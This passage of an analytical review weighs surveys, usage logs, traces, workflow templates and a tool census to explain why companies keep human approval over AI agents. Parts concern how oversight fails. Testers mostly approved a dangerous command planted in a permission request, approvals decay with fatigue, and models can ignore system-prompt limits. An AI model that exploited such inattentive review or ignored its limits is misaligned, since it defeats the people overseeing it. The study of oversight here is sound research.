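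The questionnaire asked which categories were most important for development and deployment, but Pan and colleagues treat the ranking as a list of challenges. A builder who ranked reliability first may already have it under control. Most respondents were also technical staff, and their colleagues in legal and risk departments would probably have ranked the categories differently. Because the sample covered deployed systems, it left out companies that had abandoned an agent over compliance.

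The ranking is therefore weak evidence against a narrow version of the assurance explanation, in which builders worry most about laws and liability. It provides little evidence about the broader version, in which a company wants evidence of good behaviour before it lets an agent act alone. It also does not establish the model explanation, since reliability depends on the whole system. The interviewed teams mostly improved reliability by changing the system around the model, for example by restricting the agent's tools.

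### Updates that teams cannot judge

Start-ups often lack the means to tell whether their product is getting better, according to a survey in *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The survey, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026, covered 27 AI product companies linked to one start-up accelerator. When asked whether they were confident after each model update or change of instructions that the new version was better, 63% reported low confidence, 7% none, and only 26% (seven companies) high confidence.

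Their testing was also limited. Seven companies (25.9%) had no explicit criteria for a good result. Nine relied solely on a small set of sample cases inspected by hand, three had structured test sets with automatic evaluation, and six used the results of live comparisons in further development. In 70.4% of the companies, developers did the testing as a side task, and in 11.1% the only check was user reports after release.

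Nine companies had automatic tests or live comparisons, and seven felt confident about updates. We would expect similar numbers if the tooling explanation were right, but Lu and colleagues don't report whether these were the same companies. They also describe the high-confidence group as having established evaluation systems and the low-confidence group as lacking reliable ones. If the answer options were worded that way, a company couldn't say that it had good tests and still doubted its updates.

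These results suggest that the model and tooling explanations depend on each other. Suppose the shop replaces its refund agent's model with one that makes half as many mistakes. Without a test set to measure the improvement, the owner sees only a few unfamiliar errors in the first week and has no grounds for reducing the clerks' checks or giving the agent more autonomy.

The start-ups also reported problems with the models. Unstable or inconsistent output was a core technical challenge for 59.3%, failure to follow instructions in complex situations for 51.9%, and factual errors for 40.7%. Only 14.8% named safety or compliance risks. These figures give limited support to the model explanation, because the question was about technical challenges and most of the companies were at an early commercial stage or earlier, when a firm with a few clients has less to lose from an audit than a bank does.

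*AlphaEval* also gives a reason to be cautious about blaming the model. Lu and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, on their test tasks inside two coding products. It scored 64 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53 in OpenAI's Codex. A team that saw only the lower score might have concluded that it needed a better model, when a different product around the same model would have helped. The survey also has limits. It covers 27 companies from one accelerator, 23 of the 50 invited did not respond, and Lu and colleagues present their evaluation framework as an answer to the needs it found.

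Larger companies reported a similar lack of tools, though the evidence comes from a company that sells them. In March 2026 Monte Carlo, whose products monitor data and AI systems, announced new monitoring features for agents along with the results of a survey. In the survey, 73% of enterprises would not release an agent without monitoring and alerts, and 63.4% considered the lack of monitoring a top barrier to wider use of AI. Monitoring also differs from a human check, since a company can learn from an alert that an agent has gone wrong even if nobody approved its actions in advance.

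### Regulated and unregulated firms

Comparing regulated and unregulated firms tests the assurance explanation more directly. Both can buy much the same models and tools, so if regulated firms keep more human control, the need to answer for results is a likely reason. Cleanlab, which sells software for detecting unreliable AI output, surveyed 1,837 engineering and AI leaders for *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) and based the results on the 95 who had agents live in production. In the August 2025 data, 42% of regulated enterprises planned to add oversight features such as approvals and review controls, compared with 16% of unregulated ones.

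The difference is consistent with the assurance explanation, but the figures describe plans. Unregulated firms might have had fewer plans because they already had such controls, although it seems more likely that they felt less need for them. Cleanlab doesn't state how many of the 95 were at regulated firms. If half were, about 20 regulated firms and eight unregulated ones had these plans, and the true gap could be anywhere from about 9 to 43 points because of sampling error alone. Cleanlab also has a commercial reason to emphasise the result, and its report advises readers to invest early in "reliability layers" and human feedback.

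Regulated firms also updated their agents more often, which could explain part of the gap. Cleanlab found that 70% of them updated the software behind their agents at least every three months, compared with 41% of unregulated firms. Each update can change how an agent behaves, and automatic checks may then need rewriting, while a person who reads the answers can carry on as before. Firms that update often would therefore have a reason to want approvals even without regulation. Fewer than one in three of all the teams were satisfied with their observability and guardrails, which is consistent with this explanation.

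Only 5% of the respondents named accurate tool calling as a top technical challenge, and Cleanlab concludes that most production agents are still immature. But code may already have determined most of the tool calls in these systems, or the models may have become good enough at making them. The figure doesn't show whether the teams that didn't name tool calling had solved the problem or hadn't reached it yet.

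Interviews show more clearly than these percentages why regulation leads to human checks. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software engineering. One safety-regulated company had built an experimental risk assessment system in which several agents broke possible malfunctions into parts, rated their severity and produced a table of requirements. A person made the final evaluation. For safety-related use, the company needed documented limits on the system's behavior, which it could not provide because the system may respond differently to the same input. One participant said that people in this field have to know a tool's bugs or weaknesses before they can use it in daily work.

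This is the clearest support for the assurance explanation among the interview studies. A lower error rate wouldn't satisfy the requirement by itself, because a system that fails once in 10,000 cases is still unacceptable if nobody can say which kinds of case it fails in. Better tools might eventually identify those cases, and Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues call for automated ways to judge whether output meets its requirements. In that company, the rules required evidence, and without such tools only a person could provide it.

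Companies also had reasons other than regulation for human checks. Four of the 12 companies used agents for defined tasks such as code review and fault analysis, and all four required at least that a person verify the results. Automatic tests caught some errors in code but could not establish that the code did what its developers intended. A fifth company, with a modern cloud platform and few old systems, ran several cooperating agents in production and also needed people to judge whether the output made sense. Regulation seems to have made the checks stricter. One safety-regulated company required two people to evaluate code where others might have used one.

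Confidentiality can lead companies to limit their agents more tightly. Some companies couldn't send their code or documents to an outside provider, so they ran smaller models on their own machines. Practitioners considered these less capable than the large cloud models. Agents built on them make more mistakes and need more checking, so tighter limits can reflect a company's confidentiality obligations rather than the abilities of the best existing models.

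The study relies on participants' own accounts, and four large companies each had only one participant. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues also recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew AI well, and some member companies of the research centre behind the study helped fund it. Its account of the burden of human review is still specific. At one company, code-review agents reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours, but some participants feared losing track of their own code as agents produced it faster than people could review it. Two participants said they could write the code for complex or unusual tasks faster than they could check an agent's version line by line.

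## Usage logs from Claude Code and Anthropic's API

Anthropic's February 2026 study used logs to examine how long Claude Code worked before it stopped, whether users had turned approvals off, and how often they intervened. It also examined the tool calls that other companies' agents made through the API. The Claude Code data mostly cover people supervising an agent while they program. The API data are closer to the conditions of a refund agent that serves customers all day.

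### How long Claude Code works before it stops

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every other percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from the middle of that month.

Only one turn in 1,000 is longer than the 99.9th percentile. A typical session has about four turns, so if the longest turns were spread evenly, about one session in 250 would contain one. But a small group who run long jobs every day could account for most of them. The figure shows that some users let the agent work for 45 minutes at a stretch, and that such turns became a larger share of all turns. It is weak evidence of what most users allowed, and the stable median suggests that most of them changed nothing.

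The percentile can also move when nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose experienced users account for 10% of turns, and 1% of their turns last longer than 45 minutes, while nobody else's do. One turn in 1,000 then exceeds 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If newcomers double the total number of turns, only one in 2,000 exceeds 45 minutes, and the percentile falls. Something similar may explain the decline after mid-January, because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic also suggests that people went back from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work.

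Two other sets of logs show the same pattern of many short turns and a few very long ones. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code data from customers of Jellyfish, which sells analytics on software teams.

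| Source | Whose turns | Period | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive Claude Code users | October 2025 to January 2026 | About 45 seconds | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source developers using Claude Code | February to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Jellyfish's customers | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

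Jellyfish counts in a way that makes one minute the shortest possible turn, so its median is compatible with the other two.

Jellyfish also looked at a small sample of the longest runs. One agent had run for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another was a scheduled job that checked something every ten minutes and produced no output. Both count as long autonomous runs, although neither agent spent that time making decisions.

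### From approving each action to stepping in

By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, but they could turn the requests off. About 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval among people with fewer than 50 sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

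Users who let the agent run more commands without approval also interrupt it more, because they can't stop a bad command by refusing it beforehand. If the agent starts to edit the wrong file, they have to stop it in the middle of its work. Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with monitoring and intervene when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the logs look the same whether someone watches a run and finds nothing wrong or leaves the room. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The analysis covered only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared must have averaged about five a day, which is unusual. Such frequent users may have been readier to turn approvals off from the start.

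Later data raise doubts about how much protection the approvals gave. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests bypassed. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most permission requests are for safe, routine commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. A plan is also easier to disagree with than a routine command such as listing the files in a folder.

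Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers to find out whether people were reading the permission requests. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command in place of the original request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so people at work may do better. But they would probably also become less attentive as the number of requests grew.

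The value of an approval depends heavily on the share of errors the reviewer catches. In the earlier example, checking a $4,000 insurance claim saved $72 on average, because the agent was wrong 2% of the time and the clerk caught 90% of its errors. The same check would save about $11 if the clerk caught 13.6% of errors, and $4 if the clerk caught 5%.

### What makes people pay attention

Interviews help explain why people approve so much. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, 13 of them at companies with more than 500 employees. They then surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

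Of those respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Most were more careful when the agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) or made an unexpected request (63.6%). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, described testing that the generated code worked and shipping it without reading any of it.

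Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from fatigue or a deadline. The gradual rise in auto-approval, which in Anthropic's view suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", may also be partly due to users who turned approvals off because they were tired of clicking.

The survey also asked how people oversee an agent once it has permission to work, and respondents could choose several answers:

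- 69.2% interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent when necessary.
- 52.3% checked the result at the end.
- 50.5% set limits in advance, for example by barring certain folders or commands.
- 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring.
- 30.8% reviewed changes step by step.

These percentages add up to well over 100%, so many people evidently use more than one method. About 70% watched more closely when the work was important or risky. Many may also prefer something between approving every step and approving none. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (Shukla and colleagues, 2026), 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

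Several reasons that practitioners gave Salerno and colleagues bear on the four explanations. Of these practitioners, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which fits the tooling explanation. The 31.8% who reduced their oversight after an agent had performed reliably lend some support to the model explanation. But 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrator rights. If they mean it, a more accurate model alone won't change their minds, which is closer to the assurance explanation.

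Salerno and colleagues recruited respondents through professional contacts, social media and online forums, and people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to take part. The answers are also self-reported, and what respondents say they would never allow may differ from what they allow when they are busy.

Future logs will be harder to interpret as evidence of trust, because users who never approve actions manually may just have kept the default setting. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it judges risky. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

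### Why the agent stops and why people interrupt it

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons behind 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions. The most common reasons were these:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
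| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many of these stops would happen even if the model made no mistakes. A programmer who hasn't said which of two database designs to use would still have to choose, and an agent without a password would still have to ask for it. When people interrupt the agent, their clearest complaints are that it was too slow or did too much. The largest category of reasons for interrupting combines errors with facts the agent couldn't have known, so it doesn't measure how often the model failed.

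Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than the agent asked for clarification (about 3%). The two studies cover different users and periods and may have classified questions differently, so it isn't clear which pattern is typical. This disagreement makes it risky to rely on the agent's own questions as a safeguard.

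Users also interrupted the agent much less often than they complained after it had finished. In the open-source sessions, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The rate was roughly the same in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that developers saved to their projects. These developers relied mainly on reviewing the agent's work after each turn, which a count of approvals and interruptions leaves out.

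Even these logs miss some problems. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyzed 20,574 coding sessions, could detect a disagreement between developer and agent only when the developer corrected the agent. If a developer fixes bad code by hand without comment, the log contains no complaint. Both studies also used sessions that developers had chosen to make public, and these developers are likely to be early adopters.

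### Who makes the decisions

A long turn doesn't necessarily mean that the agent decided much. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined decision-making more directly, using about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, labeled each one as planning (what to do and what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change and which commands to run), and attributed it to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

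Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about eight when users kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. These averages come from one product and aren't directly comparable to the ten-step limit that most builders reported to Pan and colleagues, which was an estimate of the most their systems could do before a user had to step in.

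Claude also took more actions per prompt when the user knew more about the task. A prompt from someone whom the classifier rated a novice led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Part of this difference comes from the kinds of work that experts do. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale added about 9% more actions. That compounds to about 40% from novice to expert, much less than the raw gap.

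Experts also had better results. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice reached verified success (for example, with passing tests) 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or above. Novices may therefore have good reason to keep the agent on shorter runs than experts do, even with the same model. However, the classifier rated expertise from the same transcript in which the work succeeded or failed, so some users may have looked more expert because their sessions went smoothly.

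The report excludes non-interactive use, in which another program or a schedule starts the agent and nobody is there to answer its questions. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity. Agents probably have the most freedom in this kind of use, and it is probably where Claude Code most resembles an agent in production. The 70% figure therefore applies only to the more closely supervised part of Claude Code's use.

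### Tool calls through the API

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other companies built, and had Claude rate each call based on its context. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

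These are shares of calls, so an agent that makes many calls counts for more than one that makes a few. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 calls in a run, all reversible, and the shop's refund agent makes four, one of which sends money the shop can't recover. One of the two runs includes an irreversible action, but only one of the 204 calls is irreversible, or about 0.5%. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of Anthropic's sample, and no other field made up more than a few percent. The 0.8% is therefore a poor guide to how often agents in customer service or finance do something that can't be undone.

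People were less involved in harder tasks. Claude detected some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic gives two likely reasons: approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

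Claude also tended to detect human involvement where there was none, which could explain some of the gap. For example, when a company's program sends Claude a customer's message to sort, the call contains human writing even though nobody is supervising it. If Claude made this mistake more often on simple tasks, the true gap is smaller than the measured one. Some of the complex calls may also have been tests. Anthropic couldn't tell test runs from production, and several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security evaluations.

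Claude also scored the calls for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Few groups scored high on both. Routine checks of whether a system was running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Companies would produce this pattern if they controlled agents more closely where errors do more harm, as the assurance explanation predicts. The earlier cost formula also predicts it, because a check is worth more when it can prevent a larger loss.

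Agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit were one exception. They averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Claude assigned the scores using general judgment without fixed criteria, and Anthropic uses them only to compare actions with each other.

### Could the models handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic concludes from the February data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, many users could loosen their limits and get equally good work. This would count against the explanation that companies limit autonomy because models aren't capable enough, at least for coding.

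Part of Anthropic's case is that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, but Jellyfish Research saw a jump. With Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of turn length had stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90 by late April. The new model seems to have prompted people to try longer runs, but turn length then returned to the old model's range. This gives some support to the idea that something other than the model was setting the limit, although so few turns are this long that a handful of users could have caused the spike.

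Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in Claude Code sessions run by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But better models would have produced both changes, in which case the staff's trust was keeping pace with the models' abilities. To establish an overhang, Anthropic would need to show that the December models could have managed with even fewer interventions.

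The comparison with outside tests is weaker. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. But a model may finish a task in a fraction of the time a person needs, and a 50% success rate is too low for most work that nobody will check. Anthropic states that the two measures aren't directly comparable and, in a footnote, that it doesn't try to reason across them. Yet in its main text it cites both as a sign that users grant models less autonomy than they can handle.

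Turns may also be short because the jobs are short, as the task explanation predicts. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the most common specific request was to explain existing code. If an agent can answer such a question in 20 seconds, allowing it to run for another hour wouldn't make the turn longer.

Better evidence for an overhang comes from people who use the same models in different settings. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared users of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent. In the week before 11 June 2026, 67.4% of users on business and enterprise plans never had two agents working at once. Among OpenAI's own workers, the share was 10.7%, and 28.6% had five or more working at once at some point. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's capability mattered, use would be similar wherever the same model was available.

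OpenAI's workers have no limits on usage, receive training and can learn from colleagues who build the system, so the gap could close as other companies acquire the same advantages. But their work may suit parallel agents better than work at an insurer or a retailer does. The number of agents a person runs measures how much work they delegate, which can be high even if they approve every important action.

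Users outside OpenAI were also giving Codex larger jobs. The share of individual users who sent at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. This could mean that an overhang was shrinking, or that the models had improved. The measure uses each user's largest request in a month, so people who send more requests are more likely to qualify, and it includes requests the agent failed to complete.

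OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models and benefit when customers let agents do more. Reports from users are less encouraging. Fortune (2026) reported in February that early users of agents meant to run around the clock found their autonomy fragile, unpredictable and laborious to manage. In the open-source sessions, developers saved only 59% of the code that agents produced to their projects. Where the agent wrote nearly all of the saved code, an automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of it. Differences between the projects and developers may explain part of the gap, but results like these give companies reason to keep reviewing the code.

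The most direct test would be to remove approvals from randomly chosen sessions and compare the results. Anthropic's August data come somewhat closer to this than its February data. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions, so it doesn't show how common such harm was overall.

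If the difference is real, it supports the tooling explanation more than the claim of an overhang. In the auto mode sessions, an automated check replaced the person's approval, so they don't show that the model could work safely without any check. Anthropic still recommends that a person review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

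## Traces, workflow files and product documentation

Anthropic's logs mostly cover programming. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, sees a wider range of products because its customers send it traces of their applications' model calls. Its *State of AI Engineering* draws on traces from more than a thousand customers, with data up to March 2026. The application made a single service call in 59% of requests to agents and three or more in 18%, which leaves 23% with two.

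### What a service call is

Datadog counted service calls, whereas Pan and colleagues counted individual actions such as model calls and tool calls, so these figures don't show that most agents take one or two steps. In its methodology, Datadog describes its measure as the number of model calls an application makes to a service. It takes a single call as a sign that an agent is "monolithic", meaning that it runs as one program instead of several that call each other. On that reading, the figures mostly show how teams divide their agents into programs. If the online shop's refund agent looks up the order, tracks the parcel and issues the refund inside one program, it could take a dozen steps and still make one service call.

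Even if every service call were one step, the two studies would measure different things. Pan and colleagues asked builders how much their systems could do before a user had to step in, while Datadog counted what happened after real requests. A customer who sends the refund agent six messages probably makes six requests. Datadog doesn't report whether a person approved anything along the way. It counts any application that uses tools, multi-step control flow or several service calls as an agent, so its sample includes fixed workflows as well as open loops.

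The published figures don't establish whether most of these requests involved only one model call. If they did, the task explanation would fit them best, since a company has little reason to build an agent and then stop it after one call.

Datadog also estimated that in March 2026 system prompts made up 69% of input tokens, the small units of text that models read. A system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions to the model, including policies and directions for using tools. Datadog concludes that companies build "heavily scaffolded" agents. But ordinary instructions can also reach this share, because an application sends the system prompt again with every call. If the shop's system prompt is 2,000 tokens long, or about 1,500 words, and each call adds 900 tokens of email and order records, the system prompt makes up 69% of the input.

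Instructions are also a weak limit, because a model can ignore a sentence telling it not to refund more than $100, whereas it can't get past code that rejects larger refunds. Some system prompt text widens what an agent can do, for example by explaining how to use another tool. The 69% is therefore poor evidence of how tightly companies restrict their agents. It also covers every application in the data, not just agents, and Datadog estimated token counts by dividing the number of characters by four.

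Datadog's error data suggest that staying within rate limits is one reason to cap agent runs, and it has little to do with trust. A rate limit is the number of calls a model provider accepts from a customer in a given time. In February 2026, 5% of model calls returned an error, and 60% of those errors occurred because the customer had exceeded the limit. In March the error rate was 2%, and rate limits caused almost a third of the errors. An agent in a long loop that hits the limit may keep retrying, which adds to the load. Datadog recommends giving each loop a budget of calls or tokens and ending it when the budget runs out. A team that followed this advice could truthfully tell a researcher that its agent had a preset limit, although the limit had nothing to do with the agent's accuracy or the company's liability. Of the four explanations, this is closest to the part of the task explanation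 that concerns cost and speed.

The traces also show that many companies were running old models. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common model in the requests that Datadog examined for March 2026. Companies tried new models quickly, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reaching 17% of organisations in its first month, but they were slow to retire old ones. Limits that look too tight for the best models of 2026 may suit the model an agent actually runs on, so anyone testing the model explanation needs to know which model that is.

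### Where n8n workflows put a person

Traces can show what an agent did without showing whether anyone approved it, but workflow files show where the designer planned for a person to give approval. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, a June 2026 study of n8n templates, looked for these points in 6,003 public workflows. The study included only templates with a language model and at least two working steps, and excluded duplicates.

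In each file they looked for language models, actions on outside services (such as sending an email or writing to a database), logic (such as a condition or a format check) and human control. They then traced each model's output through up to six links to see whether it reached an outside action and what it went through on the way.

| What stands between the model and an outside action | Workflows | Share |
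|---|---|---|
| Logic | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| A person | 167 | 2.78% |
| The output reaches no outside action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| The researchers found no model to trace from | 372 | 6.20% |

In 68.32% of the workflows, a model's output could reach an outside service with only logic or nothing in between. Of the 4,268 workflows in which the output reached an outside action, 3.9% had a person in between.

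Some of the coding rules raise the figure for human control and others lower it. The researchers counted a workflow with several paths as having a person in between if any one of the paths did, even if the others sent emails unattended. But they required strong evidence of human control, such as a dedicated approval step or a phrase like "wait for approval". Words such as "review" and "confirm" weren't enough, because they often describe the content of the task. The researchers checked 200 workflows by hand and report that their program had traced the paths correctly, so it probably didn't miss many approval steps.

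A bigger problem is the broad definition of an outside action. One template in the study checks a Gmail account every 15 minutes, sorts new messages, and saves replies as drafts, which a person still has to open and send. The researchers acknowledge that saving a draft leaves a person in control, but their stated rule for marking outside actions has no exception for drafts. The 68.32% may therefore include workflows like this one.

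The model's main job was text generation in 31.1% of the workflows and information extraction in 18.3%. It was planning or agentic execution, in which the model reasons over several steps and selects tools, in only 16.6%, so code probably decides what happens next in most of these workflows. A language model assigned these categories, and they matched the researchers' own labels in 192 of 200 cases. The study can't show how common fixed workflows are among agents in general, because n8n is a product for building workflows and people who want an open loop may well use something else.

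A missing approval step would matter more in a workflow where the model chooses which tools to use than in one where it only writes a summary that code then posts to a chat channel. In the second case, the designer has already severely restricted what the model can do. The published results don't combine the data on approval steps with the data on the model's freedom, so we can't tell whether designers added approvals where the model had more freedom.

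### Why the files and the surveys disagree

Human checks are rare in these files but common in the surveys, where 74% of the builders who answered Pan and colleagues' question about deployed agents used manual methods. Part of the reason is that a shared template may not be in use at any company. People publish templates as tutorials, demonstrations and starting points, and the n8n researchers warn that their results describe designs, not behaviour in production. An approval step needs a named person to respond, and someone who publishes a template doesn't know who that would be at another company. A business that adopts the template may add the step later in a private copy.

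People can also review an agent's work outside the workflow file, as with the Gmail drafts. A manager at the shop might, for example, read 50 of the previous week's refund emails every Monday. She could truthfully say in a survey that people check the agent's work, but her review would not appear in any workflow file. The file shows approval before an action takes effect, while survey questions about human checking often include review afterwards and testing before release. This difference alone could explain much of the gap.

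Fixed logic may also do some of the checking that a person would otherwise do. In one template the study describes, a company uploads invoices through the messaging service Slack, and a model extracts the supplier, the amounts and other fields. Code then repairs the format of the model's output, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records in a database. Clear cases go through without human review. For ambiguous ones, the workflow sends a Slack message and waits for a person to mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or to archive it.

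How good a substitute this is depends on the error. The code can catch an amount that contains letters. But if the model reads $1,400 as $4,100, the result is a valid number, and the code may detect the mistake only if the database already holds the right one. The researchers also say that checks after the model may not establish that its output is correct.

Much of the logic in the files also seems simpler than in the invoice template. The 41.80% includes workflows in which the only step between the model and the action is a parser, which converts the model's text into a format the next step can read. Only 684 workflows, or 11.4%, had error handling that the researchers could connect to a model's output. Across all the error handling they found, the usual methods were to retry a failed step or continue despite the failure, and few workflows had a dedicated procedure for failures. Designers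 who left out a person therefore did not necessarily put an equally good check in the person's place.

The 2.78% is best understood as the share of public templates with a built-in approval step. It is a reason not to assume that human approval is standard wherever companies automate with language models, but it is consistent with the finding that most builders of deployed agents use human checks of some kind.

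### The rise of tools that can change things

The traces and the workflow study don't show whether companies are giving agents more powerful tools, and LangChain's published results cover tool permissions only for 2024. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a census from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, partly fills this gap. It catalogues 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026.

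All of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers usually publish several tools together in a package called a server. Stein used a language model to sort the tools by whether they let an agent read information, reason about it, or act, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Human experts agreed with these labels 81% of the time. Over the 16 months, action tools' share of usage rose from 27% to 65%.

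Stein measures usage by downloads from two public registries, npm and PyPI, and could match download counts to 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. Each download counts as one use of every tool on the server. If the shop installs a server for its order records with three tools for reading and seven for making changes, the download adds seven uses of action tools to the total, even if the shop's agent only ever reads. The counts also leave out servers that run remotely and copies that companies keep in private stores. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out rather than those in routine production.

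The starting figure of 27% is also less reliable than the final one. It comes from the month the protocol was released. Downloads were still only about 80,000 a month in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026, so a few popular servers could have determined the early shares.

Much of the later growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. A tool for clicking on web pages counts as an action tool even if the agent clicks only to read the next page, so some of the rise may come from agents using these tools just to read. But the rise is so large that the number of agents able to change something has almost certainly grown too. Among tools from registered companies, action tools' share of downloads rose even more, from 21% to 71%.

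An agent that has tools for taking action may still need approval to use them. Stein says that autonomy depends on how someone configures a system, not on which tools it has. When Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, it could edit files and run commands, but by default it asked the user first. A company that gives its agent more action tools might end up with more approvals, at least for a while.

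General-purpose tools, however, make approval harder. A clerk who approves a request to use the refund tool knows what will happen, but a request to use the browser could lead to downloading an invoice or malware. Stein expects reviewing such requests to become arduous as these tools spread. This could add to the inattention that Anthropic found when it tested whether people read permission requests.

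The census is also mostly about programming, with servers mainly for software development and other IT work accounting for 90% of downloads. Their share was 80% on Smithery, a registry that counts uses instead of downloads, so the download data lean somewhat towards developers.

Outside IT, the most striking growth was in the number of public servers with tools for making payments, which rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In other high-stakes occupations, public tools tended to support less consequential parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions. This would fit the assurance explanation, since someone has to answer for a prescription, but a hospital that had built a prescribing tool would have little reason to publish it.

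### What the products allow

Product documentation shows whether a company could run an agent without approvals. Staufer and colleagues rated 30 products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* on the scale described earlier, from level 1 (the user directs the work) to level 5 (the user only observes). The sample consists of 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms on which companies build their own agents.

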